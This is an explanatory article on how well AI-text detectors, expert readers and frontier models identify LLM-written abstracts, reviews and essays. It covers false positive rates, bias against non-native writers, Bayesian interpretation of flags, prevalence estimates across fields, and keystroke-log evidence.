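Saha and colleagues designed their study mainly to test polish-only rules like ICML's Policy B. They gave LLMs only the human-written review and told them to improve its grammar, flow and clarity while keeping its structure, meaning and technical content. They discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. A reviewer who polished a review this way would be following the rule. Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI, and GPTZero 3.4%, even though both detectors also offer the label "mixed".

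Karr and colleagues got far higher numbers when Gemini reworked the original abstracts. The table compares the two studies, using only the older abstracts and the reviews by newer LLMs:

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts, 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after an LLM rewrite | 64% | 38% |
| Abstracts by an LLM, from the article | 97% | 84% |
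| Human reviews, 2017 or earlier | 0% | 1% |
| Human reviews after LLM polishing | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Reviews by an LLM, from the paper | 97% | 96% |

On the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates after a rewrite were higher still, at 80% for Pangram and 49% for GPTZero. The gap between 3% and 64% probably comes mostly from the instructions. Karr and colleagues' prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that the prose improved and sounded more human, and it required at least some changes without limiting them to grammar. They describe these edits as "light" and as a stand-in for the help that guidelines permit, but acknowledge in their limitations that the edits were not verified grammar corrections. STM's classification would probably count much of this as significant rewriting rather than correction.

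Pangram was also very good at detecting an LLM's wording. Given a random pair of one original and one rewritten abstract from 2013 to 2015, it scored the rewritten one higher about 98% of the time. Flagging a rewritten abstract was an error only if the rule in force allowed that much rewording, so the headline figure of 80% doesn't measure the risk for an author who fixes commas with an LLM.

The type of tool also matters. Saha and colleagues accepted every Grammarly suggestion on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labeled 89 of the results human, 11 mixed and none AI. When the researchers asked LLMs to polish in a personal style, for example with British spelling and short sentences, Pangram labeled 2.4% as AI. The choice of LLM made a bigger difference. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished, but 5.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those from a Qwen model.

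When reviewers ask an LLM to polish a review, it often adds new criticisms if the prompt includes the paper, leaves out the instruction to preserve content, or sets a generous word limit. Saha and colleagues used another LLM to find such additions, checked its judgments on 50 pairs by hand, and found about 88% of them correct. Pangram labeled about 20% of the reviews from these careless prompts as AI. A flag on such a review points to a real problem, because some of the criticism is not the reviewer's, even if the reviewer never noticed. The researchers read the flagged reviews from their careful prompts to rule out added criticisms, and concluded that those flags were false positives.

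They also tested the case where a reviewer supplies the main points and an LLM writes them up. The points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679. Pangram labeled 93% of these reviews as AI and 6% as mixed. The AI label fairly describes the wording but poorly indicates whose judgments the review contains.

Saha and colleagues conclude from these results that nobody can currently enforce a rule that permits polishing and forbids drafting. NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and they calculate that a 3% false positive rate could lead to 2,250 wrongful accusations. That figure assumes every reviewer polished their reviews with an LLM. If a quarter did, there would be about 560 wrongful accusations, still far too many for a conference that acts on the label alone. Treating only the most extreme scores as violations would lower the number but let more fully AI-written reviews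 through.

A complete ban on AI is easier to enforce against the worst cases, because a conference can act on any sign of AI with almost no risk to people who wrote unaided. But detectors catch AI polishing unevenly. Pangram labeled 75% of the polished reviews as human, while GPTZero labeled only 10.5% that way. Pangram would therefore miss most polishing under a ban, though the same labels would protect polishers under a rule that allows it.

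"Not enforceable" is still a strong phrase for this evidence. It applies to enforcement that relies only on a detector's label for a single short text. The reviews were about 350 words long, so most fit in one of the windows that Pangram scores. A full paper has many windows, and if errors in different windows were independent, a paper that an LLM had only polished would almost never have most of its windows flagged. Saha and colleagues make this point, but warn that an author's style could cause the same error across many windows. Their data can't show how often that happens.

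Saha and colleagues trained a classifier only on peer reviews, but it made more errors on LLMs that were absent from its training, and a conference can't know in advance which LLMs its reviewers will use. On the LLMs it was trained on, the classifier flagged only 1.4% of polished reviews and caught at least 99.9% of the reviews that LLMs wrote or expanded, beating both commercial detectors. On new LLMs, it flagged 11.5% of the polished reviews from a Qwen model and missed between 8% and 14% of the AI-written reviews from a Llama model.

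Deliberate rewriting of AI text can also lower detection rates, slightly in some tests and almost to zero in others.

### Expert readers

Some people can recognize AI writing about as well as the best detectors. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers $2 per text to judge whether articles were AI-written and explain their verdicts. They used 300 articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and an LLM wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. In two batches, the researchers altered the AI articles to make them harder to recognize.

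Four of the readers didn't use LLMs for writing. In the one batch they judged, they flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. A fifth reader, who edited LLM text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all of them did well on the same batch. These five experts caught 93% of the AI articles on average and flagged 3% of the human ones. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were right.

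Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The non-experts were guessing, yet they rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5, close to the experts' 4.4. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experts recognized words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". An editor who has little experience with LLMs would probably do even worse on research papers, where most human prose is neutral and full of long words.

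The result people usually quote is that a majority vote of the five experts was wrong about only one article in 300. It flagged none of the 150 human articles and did slightly better than Pangram's standard model, which caught 98% of the AI articles and flagged 2% of the human ones. Individual experts were much less reliable than the vote:

| Reader | AI articles caught, all batches | Human articles flagged, all batches | Worst batch |
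|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 7% | Flagged 23% of human articles |
| Expert 2 | 88% | 12% | Flagged 30% of human articles |
| Expert 3 | 59% | 2% | Caught no AI articles |
| Expert 4 | 97% | 6% | Flagged 13% of human articles |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 1% | Flagged 7% of human articles |

Expert 3 did well until the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-Pro. This reader took informal language as a sign of a human writer, and o1-Pro's articles contained enough of it to seem human. Expert 2 did worst on the articles from Claude, which this reader had never used and which tends to use different words from ChatGPT. A journal that relies on one editor with a good eye doesn't know which of these experts that editor resembles. Russell and colleagues also limit their claim to the kind of article they tested and exclude scientific papers.

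Subject experts are not necessarily good at recognizing LLM prose. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had graduate students and postdocs write eight one-page research proposals on topics they worked on. In mid-2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote proposals for the same eight projects. Four faculty members or senior postdocs then judged blind whether each of the 32 proposals was written by a human or an AI. They correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, and individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

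The reviewers' overall accuracy comes to about 77%, but 24 of the 32 proposals were by AI, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%. The reviewers did have some skill, since they correctly identified some human proposals, which that strategy would have missed. Their explanations were inconsistent, and one reviewer took a feature as typical of people while another took it as typical of AI. One reviewer admitted to guessing "AI" because they had "already selected two humans".

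The task was also hard by design, because every proposal followed the same template, with a methods section of fewer than 300 words. Liu and colleagues had also used ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the human proposals, which removed mistakes that might have helped readers identify them. By the strictest definition, then, none of the 32 proposals was free of AI help.

### General-purpose AI models as detectors

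Liu and colleagues gave the same 32 proposals to two leading models from mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and both classified all 32 correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, recognized every human proposal but only 67% of the AI ones. The two stronger models mentioned many of the features that the human reviewers had noticed, such as specific citations and realistic numbers in human proposals and round timelines and generic lists of tools in AI ones, but applied them consistently. They also judged all 32 proposals in one pass, which may have helped, because three AI versions of the same project resemble each other. The researchers caution that the perfect scores don't prove that detection is reliable in general, because the test included only eight human texts.

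A much larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten models 36,427 documents from 24 public data sets, one at a time, with no web access and no examples. About a quarter of the documents were peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the texts written entirely by an LLM. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none, Gemini flagged one, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged about ten (0.1%).

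General-purpose models gained this ability recently. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94% of the time. Russell and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and o1 were much worse detectors than the human experts. Until about 2025, chatbots gave worthless answers to "did an AI write this?" General-purpose models can also be cheaper than dedicated detectors. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, at the companies' standard prices.

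The models' weak point is again human text that an LLM has reworded. The best three on the full collection detected the AI's part in 81% to 83% of these documents and judged the rest to be human writing. They missed some partly because Desai and colleagues count any LLM edit, however small. One of the data sets includes versions in which the LLM changed a median of only 2% of the words, and few readers would call those AI prose. Pangram ignores edits below a certain level by design, so the researchers didn't score it on this group.

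A person who takes ideas from an LLM but writes every sentence alone leaves fewer signs of AI use. The collection has only 50 such documents, all short fiction. Opus 5.5 and Carbon correctly judged the prose to be human in all 50, but identified the ideas as AI-generated in 64% and 62% of them. Fable 5.2 did so in 98%. However, 50 short stories are weak evidence about research papers, whose ideas follow very different conventions.

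Dates can mislead the models. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a document because it contained a date earlier than 2022. When it used this argument on texts in which AI had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. A literature review that discusses only older work, or a polished version of an old draft, could trigger the same mistake.

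The study adds only so much to the others because one co-author, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, and because its 24 data sets include reviews from Saha and colleagues and abstracts from Karr and colleagues. Some of these texts may also have been in the models' training data, so the researchers added 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. We don't know who wrote those articles, so we can't tell whether the models or Pangram were wrong.

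When an editor asks a general-purpose model whether an AI wrote an anonymous review, the model may also be able to identify the reviewer. In the same study, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, using only the text.

### Non-native English writers

The most serious charge against detectors is that they wrongly flag the work of people who write in English as a second language. It comes mainly from a 2023 study by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum and, for comparison, 88 essays by American eighth-graders. TOEFL is an English test that many foreign university applicants take.

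On average, the seven detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and very few of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity (more predictable wording) than the rest, which fits the idea that detectors based on predictability misclassify simple English as machine-written.

The groups differed in age, in the task and probably in how much they had rehearsed for it, so the gap between them can't be put down to native language alone. But the 61% is alarming even without a comparison group, because humans wrote these essays and the detectors got most of them wrong. Anyone who used those products to judge foreign students in 2023 was making false accusations at a rate that no institution should accept.

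Newer evidence suggests that the best current detectors no longer have this problem. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram was not biased against non-native speakers, though they were testing their own company's product. The collection that Desai and colleagues used includes 657 human essays by English learners. Before calculating false positive rates, they removed only human texts in other languages and web text of doubtful origin, so the learners' essays should be among the 9,687 English texts that remained. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of those texts, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. At the 2023 rate, detectors would have flagged about 400 of the learners' essays.

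Since there were no errors on the 657 essays, the true error rate for such texts is probably below 0.5%. However, the essays are public, so some of the detectors may have been trained on them, and learners' school essays differ from journal articles by researchers who work in a second language. Good results for Pangram and a few leading models also don't show that every other product is accurate, especially free ones that still rely on perplexity.

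Karr and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that detectors compound the risk for English learners. They didn't test any non-native writers. They reason that these writers have good reasons to use AI for translation or clarity, and that detectors flag text after such help. Their measurements also don't fit the 2023 explanation very well. Among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram and GPTZero gave higher scores to those with more long words and academic vocabulary, the opposite of simple English. That analysis mixes the originals with the LLM rewrites, so the pattern may reflect how Gemini writes more than which people are at risk.

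The strongest argument against detectors is still the one about AI help. Saha and colleagues tested it by translating human reviews into another language and back into English, with a different program for each direction, as a substitute for reviews first written in that language. Pangram had flagged none of the English originals. After translation through Chinese, it labeled 1.1% of the reviews as fully AI with the two programs in one order and 4.5% with the order reversed.

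A detector can treat unaided writers equally and still flag non-native writers more often. For example, a conference might allow AI polishing and use a detector that flags 3.1% of polished reviews and no unaided ones. If 60% of non-native reviewers and 20% of native speakers polish their reviews (invented shares), the detector will flag 1.9% of the first group and 0.6% of the second, though all the flagged reviewers followed the rules. Under a complete ban, the same flags would be correct, and the burden on non-native writers would come from the ban rather than the detector.

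## What does a flag show about one writer, and a flag rate about a body of writing?

How strongly a flag indicates that one writer used AI depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI use is in the writer's group. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a text to a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If 100 of them (10%) used AI, the detector flags 90 of those and 9 of the other 900, so 91% of the flags are correct. If only 20 of them (2%) used AI, it flags 18 of those and about 10 of the other 980, so only 65% of the flags are correct.

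This calculation is Bayes' rule. With prevalence p, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the probability that the writer of a flagged text used AI is:

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia work through a larger example of a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations. Their figures are in the table, under those from the earlier example.

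| Group | Broke the rule | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 writers | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 1,000 writers | 2% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 20,000 submissions | 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| 20,000 submissions | 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| 20,000 submissions | 1% | 5% | 160 | 990 | 14% |

An editor who has other reasons to suspect a writer can start from a higher probability than the group's prevalence. If a co-author has complained, and the editor thinks AI use is as likely as not, a flag from the first detector raises the probability to 99%. But the other reasons have to be separate from the prose. An editor who scans a paper because it sounds like ChatGPT, and then treats the flag as independent confirmation, is partly counting the same evidence twice.

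With the best detectors, the base rate matters much less. Pangram wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text and misses 0.34% of AI text, according to the company's own figures, cited in Ronacher (2026), *Interpreting Pangram*. At those rates, the group with 2% prevalence would produce 20 true flags and 0.04 false ones. A flag would then be almost conclusive evidence that AI produced the wording, provided the rates hold for that text.

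### When the advertised error rate doesn't apply

A false positive rate is an average over the human texts someone tested. Suppose 1% of the human texts in a vendor's collection are lab reports, and a detector flags 0.4% of those and none of the rest. The vendor can truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.004%, but a teacher who checks only lab reports will see a rate of 0.4%, which is 100 times higher.

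In October 2026, for example, the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing was accused of using AI after Pangram flagged almost all of his short story. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that he calls the story entirely his own work and that the company claims an error rate of one in 24,000. That rate makes a false flag unlikely if prize-winning African fiction resembles the texts Pangram tested. Readers can't check whether it does, and they don't know how many stories people scanned before this one made the news.

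Error rates can rise sharply on web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and the perplexity-based Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, where every flag is an error. The two detectors both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance if their errors were unrelated. That expected number implies that the two false positive rates multiply to about 0.3%, as 5% and 6% would. Those rates are over a thousand times what Pangram advertises for its commercial product, Pangram 4, which did much better here. In the smaller samples Pangram 4 scored, it and Binoculars never wrongly flagged the same page.

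If two detectors make unrelated errors on human text, acting only when both flag a text removes most false accusations. This lowers the detection rate less than one might expect, because AI texts that are easy for one detector to recognize tend to be easy for the other. Requiring both flags wouldn't protect someone whose draft an LLM had polished, because both detectors would be reacting to the same real AI phrasing.

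The error rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's was also much higher with "mixed" included. A university that quotes the vendor's rate for "AI" but also investigates "mixed" essays is therefore understating its false positive rate.

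Testing a detector on an archive of old texts in the same genre is the best check available to most institutions. The archive needs to be fairly large, because even 300 old essays with no flags show only that the false positive rate is probably below 1%.

### AI wording and broken rules

Even a correct flag shows only that an LLM supplied wording, not how much of it. deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes a passage that Pangram labeled entirely AI when 23% of the words came from an LLM. In dozens of such trials he never got a mixed result. The likely reason is that Pangram scores text in windows, and a short passage has too few of them for a meaningful percentage.

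A flag also doesn't show whether the writer broke a rule. Suppose 1,000 reviewers work under a policy that lets them polish a review with an LLM but not have an LLM write it. As an invented example, say 20 had an LLM write the review and 300 used one to polish their own. In the test on peer reviews, Pangram flagged 97% of AI-written reviews and 3.1% of polished ones. At those rates, it would flag about 19 of the first group and 9 of the second. About a third of the flagged reviewers would have followed the rules, even if the detector never flagged an unaided review.

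Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia proposed in September 2026 that conferences test whether a writer worked in a way the policy permits, rather than whether an AI wrote the text. A conference would first list permitted, forbidden and undecided ways of working. Expanding a reviewer's own notes into a full review, for example, is undecided. The conference would then produce sample reviews in each way from the same manuscripts, and choose the false positive rate it will tolerate among people who follow the rules. It has to choose the rate before any case arrives, because nobody can set it impartially with a particular reviewer in mind.

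The output would be a statement that the accused reviewer can answer. One example is an estimated 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting, with a warning that the estimate is poorly calibrated for reviews under 300 words. A bare score, such as "The detector returned 0.87", gives the reviewer nothing to dispute. A finding would lead first to a request for clarification and then to human review, and the detector's report alone could never justify a sanction.

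Nobody has yet shown that such a test works. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia hypothesize that it would better separate permitted from forbidden work, but they acknowledge that polished, expanded and fully AI-written reviews can read alike. So a test that uses only the text will often have to return "insufficient evidence". Most of the improvement would come from other evidence, such as a disclosure, an earlier draft or the log of a chatbot that the conference provides, and some of that is invasive to collect. Setting the tolerated error rate and letting the accused respond would help even without a better detector.

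### The Hausmann essay

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* published an essay against the Trump administration's tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann. On August 13 a freelance writer dismissed it online as AI slop, as Saunders (2026) recounts in *No One Has Run the AI Studies*. On August 15 the political scientist Brendan Nyhan followed with a Pangram scan that put the essay above 70%. The newspaper added a note to the essay and began a review. According to the note, which Drezner (2026) quotes in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, the essay was an AI-condensed version of a longer draft, and the newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. Hausmann said he hadn't known about the rule.

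The scan correctly detected that an LLM had shaped the wording. That was close to proof of a breach, because the newspaper's rule forbids any AI wording, however it got there. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia treat such bans as the special case in which an ordinary detector tests for what the institution wants to know. Even so, the newspaper's note, rather than the scan, established what had happened.

The scan couldn't show whether Hausmann had condensed his own essay or had an LLM write one from a short prompt, since either could score above 70%. An editor could settle that by checking whether each argument in the published version was already in the longer draft. Drezner points out that the essay builds on more than 20 years of Hausmann's research on what he calls "dark matter" in the trade balance, so an LLM is unlikely to have supplied the main idea. Drezner still considers the AI use a clear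 ethical breach, though he is less sure how serious it was. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, questions whether it makes sense to forbid writers from condensing their own work with AI.

The same scan would not have indicated a breach at another newspaper. Dupré (2026) reports in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* that the *Wall Street Journal* lets opinion authors use AI without disclosing it, so Druckenmiller's op-ed broke no rule. Saunders describes a similar case from the same month, in which the Berkeley mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova used AI to edit an op-ed in the *San Francisco Standard*, which permits that. A student newspaper ran the piece through Pangram anyway and published its score of 33%. Stankova ended up defending herself, and her argument about admissions went undiscussed.

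### From a flag rate to a prevalence

It is easier to estimate how many people in a group used AI than to identify them. An analyst can subtract the expected false flags and add the expected misses without knowing which texts they are. The flag rate is the sum of true and false flags, d × p + f × (1 − p), and solving for p gives:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

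In the first group of 1,000 writers, the detector flagged 99, or 9.9%. Subtracting 1 gives 8.9, and dividing by 89 gives a prevalence of 10%. In the second group it flagged 2.78%, and 1.78 divided by 89 gives 2%, which is the correct prevalence even though a third of the flags in that group are wrong. Real samples also vary by chance, so a flag rate of 9.9% among 1,000 writers would give a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%.

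The formula gives accurate estimates only if its error rates are accurate. If the analyst assumes a false positive rate of 1% and the true rate is 2%, the estimate for the first group is 10% when it should be 9%. The estimate for the second group is 2% when it should be 0.9%, more than double the correct figure. When few people use AI, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed false positive rate.

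The detection rate causes a different problem, because it depends on how writers used AI. Suppose half of the AI users only had their drafts polished, and the detector catches 90% of the fully AI-written texts but none of the polished ones. The average detection rate is then 45%, and a flag rate of 9.9% corresponds to a prevalence of about 20%. Either 10% or 20% is a reasonable estimate, depending on whether it counts only writers who had an LLM write the text or everyone who used one.

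### Estimates from word counts

Researchers can also estimate prevalence without classifying any text, by counting the words that LLMs overuse. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase about 490,000 abstracts from 2020. "Notably" was roughly 60 times as likely to appear in the rephrased abstracts as in the originals.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "notably" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 6.1% of LLM sentences, and 0.7% of a journal's sentences from 2025. We can put these rates into the correction formula by treating the word as a detector. The journal's rate exceeds the human rate by 0.6 points, and the LLM rate exceeds the human rate by 6 points, so the estimated share of LLM sentences is 0.6/6, or 10%.

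The mixture method extends this to the whole vocabulary. A team led by Weixin Liang, who was also the first author of the 2023 study of TOEFL essays, introduced it in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), and Wu and Yao use the same method. It has three steps:

1. Calculate how often each word appears in sentences by people and in sentences that an LLM has rephrased.
2. For each sentence in the new texts, calculate how probable its combination of words is under the human frequencies (L_H) and under the LLM frequencies (L_A).
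3. Treat the collection as a blend in which a share α of the sentences follows the LLM frequencies, and find the α that makes all the sentences together most probable.

For a single sentence i, the blended probability is:

$$L_i(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,L_H + \alpha\,L_A$$

The result is one number for the whole collection and does not classify individual sentences. It depends on a good guess about which LLM people use and how they use it, because the word frequencies in the first step come from one model and one prompt.

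The excess-word method estimates LLM use without needing samples of LLM text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues counted how many PubMed abstracts contained each word in each year. They projected the 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared the forecast with the actual count. In the "notably" example, the excess is 0.6 percentage points. The prevalence of LLM use must therefore be at least 0.6%, since each LLM text can add at most one text containing the word. An exact figure would require knowing how often LLMs use the word.

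Counting a single word gives a very weak lower bound on LLM use, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one of many such words. They estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 had been processed with an LLM. Such a bound falls if authors learn to delete "delve", and it is too high if people who never use an LLM pick up its vocabulary from what they read.

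### Current estimates for research papers

In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in LLM-generated ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning with the mixture method and Pangram. Both used only the title and abstract, and an LLM sorted the papers into reviews (including position papers) and others. The table shows the estimated share of LLM-generated papers in computer science:

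| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review papers, mixture method | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, mixture method | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Review papers, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Reviews have a higher rate of LLM-generated papers than other papers do by both methods, but there are far fewer reviews. By the mixture estimate, about 3,400 reviews and 26,700 other papers in 2025 were LLM-generated, so the ban covers only a small share of them. The 43.3% figure for reviews has a margin of roughly 10 percentage points either way, because Pangram scored only about 100 reviews a year.

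Calling a paper "LLM-generated" because its abstract was flagged also overstates the evidence. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 58% of them. Many authors seem to have used an LLM mainly for the abstract. If a paper counts only when its full text is also flagged, the shares for 2025 fall to about 26% of reviews and 16% of other papers. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers didn't check the full text of papers whose abstracts weren't flagged.

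Economics shows a similar rise. Goldsmith-Pinkham used free credits from Pangram to scan economics papers on arXiv and working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Pangram flagged almost none of the papers from 2022. By 2026, it classified at least one 300-word window as AI in nearly half of the arXiv papers and roughly a quarter of the NBER papers, with most of the growth since 2025.

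Papers from 2022 had about as many windows that Pangram could have wrongly flagged as later papers did, yet it flagged almost none. This suggests that false positives explain little of the increase. The figures show how many economists now let an LLM word some passage, but they give little indication of how many papers an LLM mostly wrote.

Estimates for published journals in earlier years were smaller. UMass Amherst's *Study Finds Accelerating Adoption of AI Language Models in Economics Research Papers* describes a word-based analysis of 25 leading economics journals, in which doctoral students Maryam Feyzollahi and Nima Rafizadeh estimated an increase of 2.85 percentage points in 2023 and 6.67 in 2024. Economics papers can take years to appear, so many of those articles were written before ChatGPT existed.

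### Applications to MATS

MATS, a fellowship that places researchers in AI safety with mentors, ran the written answers of its summer 2026 applicants through Pangram. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one field that scored 0.9 or higher, where 1 means AI text with high confidence. Pangram flagged 7% of first writing samples, 22% of the answers explaining applicants' top three choices, and about half of the answers to the technical governance questions.

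The cut-off of 0.9 hardly matters, because only one of the 1,977 answers about top choices scored between zero and 0.9. Of the rest, 1,546 scored zero and 430 scored 0.9 or more. Correcting for detector errors would only raise 22% to about 22.5%, given a detection rate of 97% and almost no false positives. The definition matters most, because an applicant who answered more questions had more chances to be among the 772.

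MATS doesn't say in its analysis what it had told applicants about AI. It refers to the "current implicit penalty" and suggests a clearer policy from the start, which implies that applicants had not been given an explicit ban. The 37% therefore can't be read as a rate of cheating or broken promises. MATS also warns that a high score isn't proof of guilt and that some applicants may only have edited with ChatGPT or Grammarly.

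Mentors ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answer about their top choices scored 0.9 or more, and 9.7% of those whose answer scored zero. MATS can't tell whether its reviewers marked down AI prose or whether the applications in the first group were weaker.

### Fields and countries with different styles

Another objection to comparing groups is that some people wrote like an LLM before LLMs existed. Wu and Yao tested this on journal abstracts from 2021, when the true share of ChatGPT text was zero. They divided the papers into 234 combinations of country group and field, and applied the mixture method with the same word frequencies for all of them. The estimated AI share averaged 4.4%, but it was below 1% in mathematics and physics and 17% in economics and the humanities. It was about 9% for the United States and between 0% and 1% for Russia.

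If the same method gave 25% for both economics and physics in 2025 (an invented figure), correcting each for its own 2021 baseline would leave about 10% in economics and at least 24% in physics.

Wu and Yao address this by calculating separate word frequencies for each combination of country and field. This left the average for 2021 about the same but cut the spread between groups by more than two-thirds. Compared with these separate benchmarks, the common one overestimated AI use in 2025 most strongly in the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, and underestimated it in Russia, Brazil and Japan. The 2023 detector tests showed the opposite bias, against non-native writers. Nobody knows the true shares for 2025, so the separate benchmarks are only a more plausible standard.

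Elazar and Antoniak found the same problem within a single field. On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, the mixture method gave an AI share of 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. They used the correction formula to remove these baselines, assuming no misses. The figures in their table are corrected, so the 28.2% for reviews in 2025 was about 38% before correction. The correction also assumes that the baseline would have stayed the same without LLMs, which gets harder to defend with every year since 2022.

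The objection is much weaker against Pangram. It flagged none of the computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT and almost no economics papers from 2022, although economics was one of the fields where the word counts were least accurate. Anyone using it to compare countries should still run it on older papers from each country first.

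## What can a record of the writing process add?

The scan of Hausmann's essay did not show how an LLM's wording got there. A process record can sometimes settle this, because it shows which parts the writer typed, which parts were inserted as a block, and what changed afterwards. It is very good at identifying text that was pasted in whole, but poor at distinguishing work that mixes human and AI writing from unaided work.

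### What a log contains

A script on a survey page can record every key press and its time, the text of every copy and paste, and every switch to another window. A word processor's version history is less detailed, but it shows how a document grew over days.

Unaided writing has a recognizable typing pattern. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) draws on older psychological research that divides writing into planning, putting ideas into words, and revising. People pause for a long time while they plan, type in bursts about a clause long, and delete and retype as they revise. Copying out an existing text is mainly reading and typing, so it lacks most of this pattern.

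| Signal | Unaided writing | Pasted AI text | Retyped AI text | Mixed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses and bursts | Short bursts, long pauses | One huge block, then slow reading | Long, even bursts with short pauses | Typing, with small blocks in between |
| Deletions | Frequent | Few | Few | Frequent |
| Key presses | More than the final text needs | Far too few | About as many as the text needs | Slightly too few, or normal |
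| Pastes | None, or the writer's own text | One or more long ones | None | Several short ones, or a reworded draft |

Window switches are a weak signal of AI use because people leave a page for many reasons. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found the signal weak among survey participants.

### Delegation and collaboration

In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (September 2026), Davalos and Zhang tested how well timing alone separates these ways of working. They reanalyzed 1,447 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays in an editor that offered suggestions from GPT-3, an early LLM. The editor had tagged every insertion as the writer's or the model's. They treated the 194 sessions in which the writer accepted fewer than three suggestions as nearly unaided writing, and the other 1,253 as mixed work.

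No public data set shows people pasting a whole AI text and lightly editing it, so Davalos and Zhang simulated 400 such sessions. Each simulated writer pasted one to three blocks that made up 90% to 98% of the document, then changed 3% to 12% of the characters at a pace taken from a real writer.

A classifier then sorted the sessions into the three groups using eight features, none of which required knowing where any text came from. Four describe bursts, meaning stretches of text that appear without a two-second pause: the largest burst, the median, the 95th percentile and how much the sizes vary. The others are the usual gap between key presses, the number of pauses, the amount of deletion, and the length of the final text relative to everything the writer produced along the way. The medians for three of the features were:

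| | Nearly unaided | Mixed work | Simulated pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest burst, in characters | 242 | 167 | 1,477 |
| Pauses per 100 logged events | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Gap between key presses, in milliseconds | 112 | 144 | 145 |

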